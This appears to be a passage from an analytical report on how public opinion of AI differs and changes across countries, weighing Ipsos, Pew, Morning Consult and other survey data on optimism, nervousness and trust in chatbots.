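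Enthusiasm for AI fell in Indonesia as well as in the English-speaking countries. Indonesia's lead over the United States went from 43 points to 39 on benefits and from 42 to 43 on excitement. Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence* reports that enthusiasm is growing in some countries and waning in others, and that people's views increasingly depend on where they live. That description fits India compared with Canada, but not Indonesia or Thailand compared with Canada. In Thailand, the share seeing more benefits fell from 78% to 74%.

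#### India's unstable figures

India accounts for much of the apparent divergence. The share of Indians seeing more benefits than drawbacks was 71% in 2022, 65% in 2023, 62% in 2024, 67% in 2025 and 80% in 2026. India's lead over the United States narrowed from 36 points in 2022 to 23 in 2024, then widened to 42 in 2026, so whether the two countries appear to be converging or diverging depends on which years are compared.

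Nervousness among Indians also fluctuated. It fell seven points between 2023 and 2024, then rose 14 points by 2025, leaving it only seven points higher than in 2023.

Changes of 13 or 14 points in a year are too large to be sampling error, since Ipsos interviews about 2,200 people in India. They could be real, but a change in how Ipsos finds and interviews people seems more likely. The first round was entirely online, but by 2024 most of the Indian interviews were face to face. The blank columns in the 2026 report would make sense if Ipsos no longer considered the earlier figures comparable. Until Ipsos explains the blanks, India's 80% can't safely be treated as a rise from 67%.

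#### Pew's two international rounds

Pew's international surveys don't yet show whether opinion has shifted. The median share of people mainly concerned about AI was 34% in 2025 and 37% in 2026, but the two rounds covered different sets of countries, so only countries surveyed in both can be fairly compared.

In Brazil concern rose from 48% to 52%, about as much as sampling error could produce with about a thousand interviews each year. Horváth reports a rise in Hungary too. Nigeria seems to have moved the other way. In 2025 slightly more Nigerians were mainly concerned than mainly excited, but in 2026 excitement was ahead, if the Russian summary of Pew's results is right. Brazil and Nigeria are both middle-income countries, but Brazil has reached the American level of concern while Nigeria seems to be moving away from it, so an average of the two would describe neither country.

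### Trust in AI companies and their products

The University of Melbourne team had also surveyed 17 of its 47 countries in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release. By the second survey, in late 2024 and early 2025, people in those countries had become less willing to trust AI and more worried about it, even though many more were using it. This agrees with the jump in the Ipsos series. But only four of the 17 (Brazil, China, India and South Africa) are emerging economies, so the overall trend mostly reflects rich countries.

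Laughlin, using Morning Consult figures, reports that net trust in ChatGPT rose in 12 of 15 countries between April 2025 and April 2026. It rose by 11 points in Indonesia, 10 in India, 8 in Brazil and 6 in Vietnam, and by between 2 and 5 points in South Korea and seven European countries, including Britain. It fell by 1 point in the United States, 3 in Canada and 7 in Australia.

This is the best evidence that public opinion in rich and poor countries is diverging. The countries that already trusted ChatGPT most gained the most. The four lower-income countries gained nearly 9 points on average, the eight countries in the middle gained about 4, and the three at the bottom lost nearly 4.

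It is hard to square with Ipsos, whose Indonesian respondents became noticeably less likely to see more benefits than drawbacks over almost exactly the same twelve months. One explanation is that net trust in a brand rises when more people have heard of it. Suppose a share $k$ of people have an opinion about ChatGPT and a share $t$ of those trust it. Net trust is then

$$k\,t - k\,(1-t) = k\,(2t-1)$$

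Net trust, the share of the public who trust a chatbot minus the share who distrust it, can rise as more people form an opinion, even if nobody changes their mind. If three-quarters of the people with an opinion trust ChatGPT, net trust is 35 points when 70% of the public have an opinion and 45 points when 90% do. Indonesia shows about the same ten-point rise. This effect probably also explains much of Gemini's 31-point gain in Vietnam. It would raise net trust less in the United States, Canada or Australia, where trust and distrust are more evenly balanced and new opinions nearly cancel out.

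Trust in a brand is also narrower than approval of AI. A person in Jakarta may decide ChatGPT is reliable while becoming less sure that AI in general is good for Indonesia.

### Whether the gap is closing

The gap between middle-income and high-income countries in the share of people who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI went from 19 points in 2022 to 16 in 2025. Sampling error on a change of this kind is about 2.7 points, which the narrowing only just exceeds. The gap in excitement went from 21 points in 2023 to 19 in 2025, a change within sampling error.

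If the gap narrowed, it was because rich countries became more favourable towards AI. The share seeing more benefits rose in 13 of the 16 countries, including by 12 points in Germany and 10 in France, increases that Stanford HAI also reports. The average for Britain, Canada and the United States also rose at first, from 35% in 2022 to 42% in 2025, but fell to 37% in 2026.

Opinion in rich and poor countries has not clearly converged or diverged. But on measures of excitement and brand trust, several English-speaking countries seem to be diverging from everyone else, including the rest of the West. The optimism gap is therefore growing when measured against the United States or Canada, but may well be shrinking when measured against Germany.

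The ranking of countries is very stable. Across the 24 countries, the share of people who see more benefits than drawbacks in 2022 has a 0.95 correlation with the share in 2025. This is stable enough to support a claim about which publics like AI products more.

Public consent to AI depends on how people feel about it, not only on how they compare with people in other countries, so a stable ranking of countries is not enough to establish consent. Levels of feeling have been much less stable than the ranking. In Chile and Hungary, the share of people nervous about AI rose from around a third in the first survey round to 60% and 55% by 2025. Anyone who inferred Chileans' consent from the first round would have relied on opinions that changed considerably after the release of ChatGPT, a fairly harmless product by the standards of frontier AI.

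### Does worry follow awareness?

One forecast is that public opinion in lower-income countries will come to resemble Western opinion as people there hear more about AI. On this view, Westerners became worried first because they heard about AI first, and Kenyans and Indians are a few years behind.

ChatGPT made AI far better known, and nervousness rose in every country that Ipsos could compare. The timing of that rise is the best evidence that worry increases with awareness, but worry did not keep rising as awareness did. According to the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), the share of people who had heard of at least one of 13 AI tools rose from 78% in 2024 to 90% in 2025. Average nervousness in the Ipsos countries rose by two points over about the same period and then fell back.

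Ipsos asks people each year whether they know which products and services use AI. Across the 24 countries, the correlation between the change in this claimed knowledge and the change in nervousness from 2022 to 2025 is almost exactly zero. If awareness causes worry, nervousness should have risen most in the countries where this knowledge spread most. In Malaysia, claimed knowledge rose by ten points and nervousness by seven, while in Colombia claimed knowledge fell by eight points and nervousness rose by 17.

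People may be poor judges of their own knowledge, and changes of a few points in samples of 500 are mostly noise. Both problems would make any real correlation look weaker than it is, so this test is evidence against the forecast but does not refute it.

A more serious problem with the forecast is that many respondents in middle-income countries, such as educated city-dwellers in Mexico or Turkey, have already been through what it predicts. Their nervousness rose as much as it did among people in rich countries and is now at the same level, but they are still much more likely to think AI is worth having.

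Online panels miss some people, such as the large share of Kenyans and Indians who had heard nothing about AI when Pew interviewed them in early 2025. The forecast could still be right about them, or they might follow their urban neighbours and become both more nervous and more hopeful.

### Does use breed approval?

The rival forecast is that using AI makes people like it, so Western publics will eventually view it as favourably as Asian publics do. Regular users were more favourable than other people in nearly every 2025 poll that compared the two groups. But people who already like AI are more likely to use it, so changes in opinion over time are better evidence than a single poll.

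AI use has grown. In the poll for Google, two-thirds of people across 21 countries had used an AI tool in the past year, and Ipsos reports large increases on both 2023 and 2024. The Reuters Institute found that weekly use nearly doubled in one year, from 18% to 34%. Wider use has not brought a similar rise in approval. In the 24 Ipsos countries, average excitement fell from 52% in 2023 to 49% in 2025, and the share seeing more benefits than drawbacks rose by one point.

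Comparisons between countries support the forecast better. Where the share of people who say they know which products use AI rose, the share who see more benefits than drawbacks tended to rise too. The correlation between the two changes is about 0.6, or 0.4 without Colombia, where both shares fell sharply. Familiarity may make people more positive. Alternatively, Ipsos may have happened to recruit a more educated sample in some years, and more educated people are more likely both to say they know about AI and to approve of it.

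Japan is the best single example supporting the forecast. Between April 2025 and April 2026, the shares of Japanese people using ChatGPT and Gemini each rose by more than 15 points, and trust in both products also rose. But excitement about AI in general had fallen in Japan, from 51% in 2023 to 46% in 2025. The new users may reverse that decline, or they may trust the chatbots they use without becoming more excited about AI in general.

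The United States is the clearest counterexample. Laughlin reports that chatbot use there rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026. Average net trust in ten leading AI brands also rose until October 2025, when it reached 12 points, but then fell to 8.5 while use continued to grow. Over roughly the same months, the share of Americans who don't trust AI at all rose from 27% to 36%. Laughlin notes that the decline in trust coincided with news of deepfakes, layoffs that companies attributed to AI, and mental-health and privacy incidents involving chatbots.
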